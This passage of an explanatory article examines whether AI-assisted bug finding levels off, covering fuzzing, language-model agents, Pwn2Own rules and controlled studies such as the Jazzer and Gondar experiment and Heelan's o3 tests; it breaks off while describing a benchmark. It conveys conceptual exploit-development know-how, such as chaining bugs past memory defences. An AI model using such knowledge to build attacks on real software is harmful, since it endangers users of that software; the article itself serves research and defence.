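# Does AI-assisted bug finding plateau? Search, reasoning and human skill in security contests

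## The question and the terms it needs

Vulnerability research is the search for flaws in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should forbid. Specialists have long done this by reading code and by using automatic tools that feed a program generated inputs until it fails. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do some of this work. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code before its launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Three months later most contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, used AI agents to develop their attacks, according to Trend Micro, the security company whose Zero Day Initiative runs the event.

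Researchers disagree about how models find bugs. A model might make many attempts, nearly all of them worthless, and keep the few that succeed, or it might work out from the code what must go wrong. Anthropic claims the latter for Opus 4.6, which it says "reads and reasons about code the way a human researcher would". According to Anthropic, the model looks at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody repaired, recognises patterns that tend to cause trouble, or follows a piece of logic closely enough to know which input breaks it. The 500 bugs it found don't show which method it used because, as Axios reported, it also had debuggers and input-generating tools. In *on the money*, noperator reports that the tool Slice, which noperator built, reliably rediscovers a flaw in the Linux kernel in a couple of minutes, for about three dollars a run. In noperator's view, this supports a hunch that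 a capable model with the right context can find complex bugs without running the program. But the bug was already public, and noperator knew what there was to find. The programmer Simon Willison attributes the models' ability to a mixture of knowledge learned in training, pattern matching and brute force.

They also disagree about whether AI will run out of bugs to find. Valentina Palmiotti, an IBM researcher who competes as "chompie" and won two prizes in Berlin, called the number of vulnerabilities that AI uncovers "asymptotic" in an interview for The CyberWire's *Can Agentic AI Really Find Zero-Days?* (2026), though she said it depends on the target. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts that model progress will be a "step function", after which much high-impact research will consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days". These views conflict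 less than they seem to, because Palmiotti was talking about how many bugs there are to find, while the essay is about how little effort finding them will take.

### One bug, from flaw to exploit

In an invented example, a picture viewer opens files that each contain a caption and a header giving the caption's length. The viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as the header specifies, without checking that they fit. If the header gives a length of 200, the viewer writes the last 136 bytes over memory that holds something else.

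The missing comparison is a vulnerability, specifically a memory-safety bug, which is a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not. It is also a zero-day for as long as the viewer's maker does not know about it or has not fixed it. If the viewer also locks private albums behind a password but opens the same pictures from its list of recent files without one, it has a logic bug. The flaw is in what the code allows, and nothing crashes.

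Finding the caption bug and exploiting it are separate jobs. A file that crashes the viewer is enough to show that the bug exists. An exploit is a program or input that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running the attacker's own commands on the victim's computer. Several defences make this harder than causing a crash. Data Execution Prevention stops the processor from running bytes that arrived as data. Address space layout randomization shuffles the positions of code and data in memory, so the attacker does not know where to aim the 136 stray bytes. A sandbox keeps even a hijacked viewer from reaching much else on the machine. An attacker may therefore need a second bug to leak a memory address and a third to escape the sandbox. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) records that the winning entries on the first day ranged from a single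 bug to a chain of four. A researcher or a model can be good at finding bugs and poor at exploiting them, or the reverse, so counts of bugs found and of working exploits measure different abilities.

### Fuzzers, agents and oracles

A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes or other violations. The common modern sort is coverage-guided, meaning that it steers by which parts of the code each input reaches. Against the viewer it would work like this:

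1. A programmer writes a fuzz harness (or "fuzz target"), a small program that hands a block of bytes to the viewer's file-reading code.
2. The fuzzer starts from a few valid picture files, its seeds.
3. It copies a seed and alters the copy at random: it flips a bit, repeats a stretch of bytes or swaps a small number for a very large one.
4. It runs the harness on the altered file and records which code ran. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise it discards the file.
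5. It saves any file that caused a crash, and goes back to step 3, often millions of times.

With luck, the fuzzer soon writes a large number into the caption length and the viewer crashes. But the header might also contain a checksum, a four-byte value computed from the rest of the header that must match before the viewer reads any further. Any change to the caption length then makes the checksum wrong, so the viewer rejects the file, and a random guess at the right value succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. A programmer can remove the check from the version under test, or a person or model that reads the code can calculate the right value. In *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, Team Atlanta, which won a United States government contest in automated bug finding, makes a similar distinction between models, which are good at structure and intent, and fuzzers, which are good at fast mutation.

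A fuzzer can also run a line of code without exposing the bug in it. It could run the viewer's copying step a million times with short captions, record the line as covered, and never trigger the overflow. In 2024 Google reported a real case in cJSON, a small library for reading data files. A harness written by a language model found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already fuzzed.

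An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a shell or debugger, reading the result and choosing the next call. Given the viewer, an agent might read the source, flag the copying step as a possible bug, write a script that builds a file with a long caption and a correct checksum, run the viewer on that file and read the crash report. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and checks. Many sources also call the scaffold a harness, but it is unrelated to a fuzz harness.

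How much the scaffold and the instructions matter is disputed. In *on llms and vuln research*, devansh calls "find vulnerabilities in this repo" a terrible instruction because it leaves the search space practically infinite, and says that a model gives a totally different result when it gets a threat model, the assumptions that matter and some history of the code. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts nearly the opposite. Palmiotti told The CyberWire that the question is an open debate, and that some startups had invested heavily in scaffolds that Anthropic's next product made obsolete.

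The last basic term is the oracle, an automatic check of whether a claimed bug or exploit is real. A crash is enough to confirm the caption bug. The album bug is harder to check because someone must first write down the rule that no private picture opens without a password, and then test for it. Without an oracle, a person has to sort real finds from false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that prompting a model to find a "problem" is cheap and easy, but responding to the report is slow and expensive. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs* attributes the real advance of recent systems to an outer loop that deals with this problem, in which agents propose a candidate bug, write code to trigger it, test whether the code works, and repair the code if it does not.

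### Three ways of working

A one-shot result comes from a single request to a model, without further human steering or repeated runs. For example, someone pastes the viewer's source code into a chat window, asks for vulnerabilities and takes the answer. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes a similar approach as the usual practice in 2025, when people told a chatbot to find bugs in a given file and write a report. According to the paper, this sometimes worked very well but mostly produced claims that nobody could turn into a working demonstration.

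Independent repetition means running the same task many times from scratch, with no run learning from another. It is useful because a model's answers vary. DZone describes a test in which the same prompt, on the same app, gave 3 findings, then 6, then 11. The later runs had found different things, not become more thorough, and some findings may be false positives. This variation is a defect for a company that wants the same scan to give the same result every week. devansh considers it useful because five runs that explore slightly different hypotheses approach the bug from different directions. If one run in ten notices the viewer's missing comparison, twenty independent runs will catch it at least once about 88% of the time, even though the individual runs don't improve.

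Iteration with feedback means trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting the next try. For example, an agent builds an image file, the viewer rejects it because the checksum is wrong, the agent corrects the checksum, and the new file crashes the viewer. A coverage-guided fuzzer also iterates, but with much less feedback. It records whether each file reached new code, but not why.

In practice people mix these, and "one-shot" is the most misleading label. A researcher might type one instruction, leave an agent to work for an hour and come back to one confirmed bug. The researcher tried once, but the agent may have opened three hundred altered files in the viewer, dropped forty suspicions and started its own fuzzer. Similarly, a script that asks a model one short question about each of a thousand source files makes a thousand one-shot requests, but the project as a whole is a search.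 "Found with one prompt" therefore describes how much a person typed. Anyone weighing search against reasoning needs to know how many fresh runs there were, how many tries each contained, and what the agent learned from the failures.

### Four meanings of "plateau"

A plateau occurs when the number of new bugs found levels off as runs, money or time increase. People use the word for at least four situations.

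| Plateau | What happens | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run | A fuzzer or agent keeps working and finds nothing new | A fresh start, new seeds, a hint |
| Over repeated runs of one model | The fortieth run reports only what earlier runs reported | Another prompt, scaffold or model |
| From one model to the next | A newer model finds no more in the same code than its predecessor did | A real gain in ability |
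| Exhaustion of the program | Few bugs remain for anyone to find | New code, with new bugs in it |

Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another. The easiest mistake is to infer from a flat curve that a program has no bugs left. In 2024 work at Google, model-written harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, and had probably been there for two decades. The existing human-written harnesses had levelled off without finding it, and Google judged that they could not have found it.

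Palmiotti's use of "asymptotic" belongs in the table's last row. She was answering the fear that AI will somehow generate zero-days that do not exist, and she meant that a program contains a limited number of them. She did not claim that models had stopped improving, and in the same interview she said Opus 4.6 had marked a big shift in what publicly available models could do.

### How Pwn2Own works

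Pwn2Own is a contest that pays people to break into widely used software in front of judges. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) named 31 targets in ten categories about nine weeks before the contest of 14–16 May 2026. The Zero Day Initiative's rules set a prize for each target, ranging from $20,000 to $250,000, with the top prize for Microsoft's Hyper-V Client, which runs virtual machines. Vendors know the categories in advance but not which bugs contestants will use.

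Contestants then prepare at home. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, the researcher flex0geek (2026) says he began active work in early March, on two targets he chose because they suited the way he works. Contestants must also appear in person, which he could not do, and his slot went unused.

A random draw on site sets the order of contestants. Each contestant gets up to three ten-minute attempts, all within half an hour. The target is fully patched and normally in its default configuration. After launching the exploit, the contestant may not touch it except to show that it worked. After a failed attempt, the contestant can troubleshoot and modify the code if any of the half hour remains.

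The first entrant to exploit a target wins the listed prize. The Berlin contest also paid for wins in later rounds, at falling rates. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Two Results* (2026) records $15,000 for a second-round win against the coding tool Cursor and $7,500 for a fourth-round win against Windows 11, both listed at $30,000. An entry may earn less if it uses a bug that the vendor already knew about or an earlier entrant had shown, which is called a collision. One team won $28,000 on a $40,000 target because one of its bugs had appeared in a previous attempt. Winners hand over the exploit and a written explanation, and the organiser passes the details to the vendor. The vendor then has 90 days to issue a patch before the Zero Day Initiative publishes the details in full.

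A quick win on stage is therefore no evidence of how the contestant found the bug. The ten minutes cover only the running of a finished exploit, which may have taken an afternoon or two months to build, with or without a model. A failure is just as uninformative, because the bug may be real but the exploit unreliable. The rules require the written explanation to include affected versions, code listings and the exploitation techniques, but not how the contestant discovered the flaw or with what tools. Trend Micro bases its reports of AI use on its staff's conversations with the teams.

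The contest's totals need similar care. Berlin reached its maximum capacity for the first time and closed submissions early, so limited stage time restricted the field that produced the 47 unique zero-days reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (Childs, 2026). For the contest that opened in Cork on 6 October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative kept the timing and collision rules but restricted entry. Contestants needed at least $15,000 in past bounties from the programme, with up to ten exceptions, and could register at most five entries each. Registration would close at 80 entries. The draw covered more than 60, according to *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026).

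### Four claims to test

The disagreement rests on four claims that experiments and contests can provide evidence on. The search claim is that models find bugs mainly through volume, so finds should grow with the number of tries, whoever or whatever makes them. The reasoning claim is that models work out what code does, so they should need few tries to find flaws that random changes almost never hit, like the one behind the viewer's checksum. The plateau claim is that new finds level off as effort grows, in at least one of the four senses above. The last claim is that much of the success depends on the scaffold and the human operator, so the same model should do markedly better or worse when its tools, oracle, instructions or the person choosing the target change.

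## Why a fuzzer stops finding new bugs: the Jazzer experiment

The simplest test of the search claim is to give a search much more computing power and count what it finds. Team Atlanta did this with Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java programs. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. Public vulnerability records supplied 19 of them, and 20 came from the AI Cyber Challenge, the government contest that the team won. The researchers planted the other 15. Jazzer exploited eight of the 54 vulnerabilities in each of two tests. The first ran on 3 processor cores for 12 hours per fuzz harness, and the second ran on 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing.

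Each of the bugs involves a sink, a call to a sensitive function such as one that runs a system command or opens a file. An input reaches the sink if it makes the program execute that call. It counts as exploiting the bug if it also triggers one of Jazzer's built-in checks, for example by controlling which command the program runs. Triggering a check confirms the bug but is not a complete attack.

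The larger test reached 29 of the vulnerable sinks, three more than the smaller one, but none of those three led to an exploit. That left 25 vulnerabilities that Jazzer never reached and 21 that it reached without triggering the check. The researchers attribute 18 of those 21 failures to conditions too intricate for random changes to satisfy. Coverage also grew little during most of the extra time. Half of the targets reached 95% of their maximum coverage within 15 minutes, and 70% did so within six hours.

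Team Atlanta calls this a "semantic gap" rather than a resource gap. One example from the contest is a deliberate backdoor in Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software. The backdoor opens only for a web request that contains a secret phrase. The code computes a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the input and compares it with the hash of the correct phrase. As with the picture viewer's checksum, random changes have no realistic chance of passing this test, but anyone who reads the source code can see the phrase. Strict input formats are a more ordinary obstacle. Team Atlanta's model-based system later exploited 35 of the bugs that Jazzer had missed, and 27 of those required a strict format, such as an archive or an XML file, which random changes tend to break.

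The choice of bugs favours this diagnosis, because all 54 are of the kind the team built its own system to find. Jazzer is also based on the design of fuzzers for C and C++, which look for memory-safety bugs that a malformed input is often enough to trigger. The experiment is good evidence that more computing power does not get a fuzzer past this type of obstacle, but we cannot infer from it how soon a fuzzer would level off on a C library.

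### What the model agents changed

Team Atlanta's system, Gondar, runs Jazzer alongside language-model agents. It starts by listing every sink in the code, which gave 8,262 candidates across the 22 projects. Simple checks and an agent then discard those that look unreachable or harmless. With GPT-5, 383 candidates remained, including 52 of the 54 real vulnerabilities.

An exploration agent then reads the functions between the program's entry point and a sink, and writes a script that builds an input. A debugger records how far the program got towards the sink, and the agent revises its script accordingly. Once an input reaches the sink, an exploitation agent tries to turn it into one that triggers Jazzer's check. Both agents pass all their inputs to Jazzer, including the ones that failed, and Jazzer mutates them further.

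| Configuration | Exploited, of 54 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer, steered towards the known sinks | 12 | $98 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

Knowing where to look explains little of the gain, since Jazzer exploited only 12 vulnerabilities when the researchers gave it the locations. They also gave the location of each vulnerable sink to a plain agent with no fuzzer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it exploited 16, for less than $19 in model fees. Gondar exploited 41 with the same model and had to find the sinks itself. Fleischer and colleagues conclude that Gondar's division of the problem matters more than the model's raw ability. But the model matters too, because Gondar exploited only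 26 and 27 with the two lightweight models. All the models date from 2025 except GLM-5, which came out in February 2026. Newer models would probably change the plain agent's score most.

The researchers gave the exploration agent 88 routes to sinks. The three strongest models found a working input for 47 to 53 of them, and in 42 to 48 cases their first input worked. This first-try success is much closer to the reasoning claim than to the search claim. Exploitation took more iteration. At most 38% of attempts succeeded with the first input, and the strongest models reached 61% to 70% after revisions and brief fuzzing. In the GPT-5 tests, seven vulnerabilities turned up only when the agents and Jazzer worked together.

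Gondar also levels off, but at a higher point. It could not exploit the last 11 vulnerabilities with any of the seven models. Exploiting most of these requires unusual variants of file formats, one format embedded in another, or several steps in the right order.

### Why the curve flattens

A tool can stop finding bugs long before the bugs run out. To see why, let pᵢ be the chance that a single run finds bug *i*. The chance that one run misses it is 1 − pᵢ, and the chance that *k* independent runs all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. At least one run therefore finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Adding this up over all the bugs gives the expected number of different bugs found after *k* runs:

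E(k) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

A hypothetical program has 100 bugs. In any run, each of the 50 easy bugs has a 0.5 chance of turning up, and each of the 50 hard bugs has a 0.01 chance.

| Runs | Easy bugs found | Hard bugs found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 9.1 | 59.1 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 81.7 |

The first run finds about 25 bugs, while runs 11 to 20 together add between four and five. After the twentieth run 41 bugs remain, though someone watching the totals might think the program was nearly clean. The tool has found almost all the bugs that are easy for it, and each remaining bug has a one in a hundred chance of being found in any given run.

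If the owner makes ten more runs with the same tool, the expected total rises from 59.1 to 63.0. With a new tool that finds each hard bug with probability 0.1, it rises to 85.7. The curve climbs again on the same program because the new tool changes the pᵢ.

For a very small pᵢ, the chance of finding the bug in *k* runs is roughly *k* times pᵢ. Multiplying the effort by 33 multiplies that chance by about 33, so a chance of one in a trillion remains negligible. Jazzer's chance of finding the Jenkins backdoor was far lower than that.

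### What the next bug costs

In a talk on fuzzing, Böhme (2023), who studies fuzzing statistically, uses a toy program that crashes only on the four characters "bad!". A fuzzer that picks all four at random needs about four billion inputs, which takes 6.3 seconds on his computer. A coverage-guided fuzzer can get the characters right one at a time, so it needs about 10,000 inputs and 150 microseconds. A tool that analyses the code and solves for each path needs only about three inputs, but it may still be slower because working out each input can take longer than generating millions of random ones.

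More machines make all of this faster, but they increase the number of different bugs much less. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this on almost 300 open-source programs, with more than four processor-years of data from the fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer. They found that finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, while each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. In their hypothetical example, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five more with 2.5 million. Going to 250 million would find at most another five. Reid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, quotes their comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one takes longer.

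This pattern follows from the formula. Suppose a program has ten bugs that turn up once in ten tries, ten that turn up once in a hundred, ten once in a thousand, and so on. A hundred tries will find nearly all of the first ten and most of the next ten, but few of the rest. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about ten bugs, so finding bugs at a steady rate requires exponentially more tries. The real effort is probably greater than the study suggests. Böhme and Falk simulated a faster fuzzer by dividing the time stamps from ordinary runs, rather than running thousands of machines. This assumes that sharing the work between machines adds no overhead.

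On this pattern, 33 times the computing should have found Jazzer at least a few more bugs. It probably found none because the two studies looked at different parts of the curve. Böhme and Falk left out programs on which the fuzzer levelled off in the first few minutes. They also discarded the seed files that came with the programs, because with those seeds discovery often stopped soon after the start. Team Atlanta kept any existing seeds, and half its targets were close to their maximum coverage within 15 minutes. The exponential rule applies when the next bugs are only slightly harder to find than the last ones, but in the Jazzer benchmark they were far too hard for the fuzzer to reach.

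### Estimating the next find

In practice, nobody knows the pᵢ. Böhme points out that a team whose fuzzer has run for a day without finding a bug still wants to know the chance that one more input will find one. The standard tool for this is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It is the number of bugs that exactly one run has found, divided by the number of runs. The result estimates how many new bugs the next run will find. If a run can find at most one bug, it estimates the chance that the next run will find a new one.

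Bugs seen only once are the best available evidence about bugs not yet seen. If pᵢ is the chance that a run finds bug *i*, the expected number of bugs seen exactly once after *k* runs is the sum of k·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹. Dividing by *k* gives the sum of pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹, while the expected number of new bugs in the next run is the sum of pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For each bug, the two differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is close to 1 for rare bugs, and the bugs still unseen after many runs are the rare ones.

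In the invented program, about 8.3 bugs will have turned up exactly once after 20 runs. Dividing by 20 gives an estimate of 0.41 new bugs in the next run, which matches the true figure. The estimate does not give the number of bugs that remain. An expected 0.41 new bugs could come from 41 bugs that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of turning up, or from 4,100 bugs that each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

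Counting bugs that appear in just one run works only if different runs can find different bugs. A fuzzer that has found one bug may keep triggering it in new ways until its owner fixes the bug or changes the fuzzer to avoid it. This repetition can cause a plateau even if the program contains other bugs.

### A plateau in compiler testing

*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes running into this and getting past it. Lebar has worked for a decade on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. He was looking for miscompiles, cases where the translated program behaves differently from the original. Many miscompiles are not vulnerabilities, but they have a good oracle because he could run both versions and compare the results.

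In January 2026 he and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a fuzzer for the compiler LLVM. It found five bugs over a few weeks, then slowed down, and he lost interest. In May he had a newer model write a fuzzer for a compiler made by NVIDIA, without looking at the code. Within three days the new fuzzer produced 40 programs that the compiler mistranslated, some of them probably because of the same bug. He attributes the difference to the model, which also did the tedious work of altering the fuzzer after each find so that it would not get stuck. A fuzzer for the part of LLVM that generates code for AMD's graphics chips found bugs at about the same rate.

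Then both of these fuzzers slowed as well, until each new bug took hours to find. Lebar asked Claude to run 50 agents at a time to search for bugs by reading the LLVM source code. They reported one every four minutes in the AMD code, and almost two a minute in the code for ordinary PC processors. In one of these bugs, LLVM splits an indivisible write to memory into two, which can silently corrupt data. Lebar thinks it would have been very hard to find with a fuzzer.

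The new rate is not directly comparable with the old one. Every bug from the fuzzer was a demonstrated miscompile, while the agents relied on their own judgement and were sometimes wrong. Lebar had checked only about 20% of the reports on the PC code, and found the agents' bugs less severe on average. He says the agents showed no sign of slowing when he stopped them, after a few hours and more than $10,000. If they were reading different files, one would expect a steady rate until the files ran out, and that rate would not indicate what a second pass would find. The episode does show that the fuzzer had levelled off with at least one serious bug still in the code.

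Lebar says that with enough money for agents he would not bother with fuzzing again. Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL, was more guarded in *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. The episode was billed as partly about whether anyone still needs fuzzers, but he did not give a direct yes or no. He called language models a fundamental shift and rejected the view that they are just fuzzing again. But in what he had seen so far, they were scaling up familiar methods and finding familiar kinds of problems, mostly in software that had always had exploitable bugs. He did not expect an endless supply of zero-days in OpenSSH, a widely used and carefully written remote-login program. For Chrome, he spoke of adding models to the existing fuzzing. Gondar's seven joint finds support that combination, at least for Java and the models of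 2025.

### Where the comparison with models holds

The formula applies beyond fuzzing, whenever runs are independent and each bug has a fixed chance of being found in a run. Twenty fresh scans of the same code, by the same model with the same prompt, meet both conditions. The total number of different bugs they find must therefore level off too, because the scans keep finding the obvious bugs and only rarely find the rest.

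A model can also have a near-zero chance of solving some problems, however often it tries. In Fleischer and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 35 of the 88 routes to sinks, although it had written at least three inputs for 33 of those. The main obstacle was indirect calls, where the code does not plainly show which function runs next, so the agent never gathered the code it needed. Better tracing tools would help more than further tries. Changing the model does not always help either, since five of the seven models, from four companies, dismissed the same exploitable sink as harmless.

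The comparison between fuzzers and AI models is weaker on which bugs are hard to find. Difficulty for a fuzzer depends mainly on how much of an input it must get right by chance before it gets any feedback, while difficulty for a model depends more on whether the relevant code is in its context and whether it interprets that code correctly. The point where a fuzzer plateaus is therefore poor evidence of where a model will plateau.

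The Good–Turing estimate also needs more care with models. A crash is a real event, but a model can report a different false positive in every run. Each one counts as a bug seen once, so the estimate could stay high on a program with no bugs left. A real bug described in two ways can also be counted as two bugs, each seen once. The count is meaningful only after an oracle or a person has confirmed the findings and merged the duplicates.

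It is less clear whether Böhme and Falk's exponential rule applies to models. The rule appears over large multiples of effort, and the fuzzers they tested on most of their programs made more than 1,000 tries a second. Fifty scans by a model cover too small a range to show it. Cost makes a longer experiment unlikely. A fuzzer costs about five cents per core per hour at the cloud prices Team Atlanta used, so its owner can leave it running for months after it plateaus. Lebar's agents cost more than $10,000 in an afternoon, and people paying that much will often stop, as he did, before they can see whether the curve flattens.

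## Repeated scans and feedback: controlled tests

Repeating a scan is worthwhile only if the model may find something it missed before. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan measured this on a single bug, which he had found by hand in ksmbd, a file server built into the Linux kernel. It is a use-after-free, a memory-safety bug in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Here, ksmbd can release the record of a logged-in user while other code still refers to it.

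Heelan sent the same request 100 times to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had recently released. The request contained about 3,300 lines of code, roughly what a person would have to read to understand the bug. He also described the server, told the model to look for use-after-free bugs, and asked it to report nothing rather than a false positive. o3 had no tools and did not see its earlier answers, so the runs were independent.

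o3 found the bug in 8 of the 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false positives (his figures add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in three runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. With an 8% chance per run, ten runs would find the bug at least once 57% of the time, and 28 runs would do so 90% of the time. But Heelan could pick out the hits because he knew the answer. Without an oracle, anyone else would have had to check 36 reports to find the eight correct ones.

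He then gave o3 the code for every command the server handles, about 12,000 lines. It found the original bug in only one of 100 runs, a lower rate than with the smaller excerpt. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding it would take about 230 runs, though one hit is little to base an estimate on. Another run reported a use-after-free that Heelan had not known about. When a user logs off on one connection, ksmbd releases the user's record even if a second connection is still using it. The smaller excerpt did not contain the logoff code, so o3 could not have found this bug from it, however many runs he made.

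### Choosing the code instead of repeating the run

Heelan's original bug is the one that noperator's tool Slice rediscovers so reliably. As noperator explains in *slice*, the tool narrows down the code before the strongest model sees any of it:

1. CodeQL, a program that searches source code for patterns, lists the places in ksmbd's 26,400 lines where an object might be released and later used. This gives 1,722 candidates.
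2. Slice retrieves the source code of the functions involved and keeps only candidates within three levels of function calls, which leaves 217.
3. GPT-5 mini checks whether the later use can really follow the release and whether both concern the same object. About nine candidates survive.
4. GPT-5 examines these in detail and decides which are real vulnerabilities.

The last step reported the right bug in all ten test runs. One run also produced a second report, which noperator had not yet reviewed.

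The choice of code may not be the only cause of the improvement from 8 in 100 to 10 in 10, because noperator also replaced o3 with GPT-5. Slice's settings also suit this bug and might not suit another. CodeQL's built-in queries missed the bug, so noperator wrote a broader one and confirmed that its results included the bug. The limit of three levels came from Heelan's experiment.

"Ten out of ten" also understates how much searching Slice does. Each run makes about 226 requests to the models, more than twice as many as Heelan made to o3 in his whole first experiment. Heelan's requests all covered the same code, while each of Slice's covers a different candidate from a list produced by CodeQL.

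### Why average success rates mislead

AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability scanning, ran a much larger test of repetition. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Simecek, Čadek and Buran (2026) tested each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, for a total of 25,000 trials. They call a run a silent failure if it ends with "no findings" although the same model may find the bug on the next try.

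The results were overdispersed, which means that they varied more than a series of coin tosses would. Suppose a model finds a certain group of bugs half the time on average. If every bug had a 50% chance of being found in each run, ten runs would all miss about one bug in a thousand. But the model may find some of these bugs almost every time and others hardly ever. Ten runs will then miss many more of them, even if the runs do not influence each other.

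After allowing for differences in the models' abilities and the bugs' difficulty, the researchers estimate κ, which gets smaller as the extra variation grows, at about 6.8. On the usual definition of κ, a model with an average chance of one in ten would catch a bug at least once in twenty runs about 63% of the time, compared with 88% in the coin-toss calculation. The discovery-curve formula still works if each bug has its own pᵢ, but using an average instead overestimates the benefit of repetition. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) found the same kind of extra variation outside security, in a mathematics test and a test of tool use.

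### Another run or another model

In *Silent Failures*, the strongest model is expected to find 26.7 of the 50 bugs in one run. Running it enough times to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more costs $41. Spreading the runs over a portfolio of several cheap models reaches the same target for under $1. Each run costs less, and a bug that one model nearly always misses may be easy for another. Using different models matters most for a high target like 45 of 50, because a single model would have to find nearly all the bugs that are hard for it.

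The researchers deliberately chose bugs that models find on some runs and miss on others. They left out bugs that models always find or never find, because repetition doesn't help with those. The benchmark therefore shows repetition at its most useful, and its figures, including the 26.7 out of 50, do not predict how many bugs a model would find in a real project.

A second AISLE study, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), did not select bugs in this way. It tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities in eight projects, four times each. Four runs found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model than one run. On average, a single run found 68% of what the same model found in four.

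Their results also help to separate the effect of price from that of variety. Four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the vulnerabilities, while one run of each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. Twelve runs split between three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66, compared with $128 for the four runs of GPT-5.6 luna. Much of the saving in *Silent Failures* may therefore come from lower prices, though variety could matter more on its harder target.

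Both kinds of repetition reached a limit. When the models also received an automatically written briefing on the code, 40 runs across all ten models found 84 of the 95 vulnerabilities. Nine of the 11 they missed were in C programs, where the evidence for a bug is often outside the file being examined. The benchmark is also selective, because AISLE's analyser had originally found all 95 vulnerabilities. The researchers also told the scanner which files to examine, whereas a scan of a whole repository would have to find those files first.

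### When new reports are not new bugs

The AISLE studies count only known vulnerabilities, but someone scanning new code sees everything the model reports. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. Every scan started from the same 30,594 pieces of code that resembled past vulnerabilities, and a language-model agent judged the candidates that remained after filtering. The scans produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

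The Good–Turing estimate divides those 55 by the ten scans, so an eleventh scan should add five or six new findings. That is far from a plateau, but according to the study, the number of vulnerabilities found may not grow in proportion to the number of findings. Repeated scans also can't make up for missing detection knowledge, the study notes, because the agent never gets to judge a bug that resembles none of the past vulnerabilities.

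There is some evidence that findings that appear in only some repeated scans are less likely to be real bugs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran models five times on small JavaScript programs and compared their reports with those of a conventional scanner made by Snyk, the security company behind the test. Of the 158 model findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the other 161, 22 appeared in every run and 80 appeared only once. Some of these 161 may be real bugs that the scanner missed. But a team that treats each new report as progress could keep paying for scans long after the number of real bugs found has levelled off.

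### Adding feedback

None of these tests lets a model learn from a failed attempt. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of feedback by giving agents the same tasks with and without it, using 22 real programs written in C or C++. In most tasks, the agent had to construct an input that makes the program take a particular branch, meaning one outcome of a decision in the code. These tasks did not require finding a bug. For the picture viewer, a task might be to build a file that passes the checksum test.

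The researchers collected these targets by running a fuzzer and recording each input that reached a new branch. They kept the input secret and gave the agent only the source code and the location of the branch. Every task therefore has a solution, and an automatic check can tell whether the agent has found one. The benchmark has three modes:

- In open-loop mode, the agent reads the code and submits an input without learning how close any of its attempts came. This isolates its understanding of the code.
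- In feedback-enabled mode, the agent has the same targets but can test an input and receive a score. The score shows whether the input took the branch, reached the right function without taking the branch, or got only part of the way there. The difference from open-loop mode shows what feedback adds.
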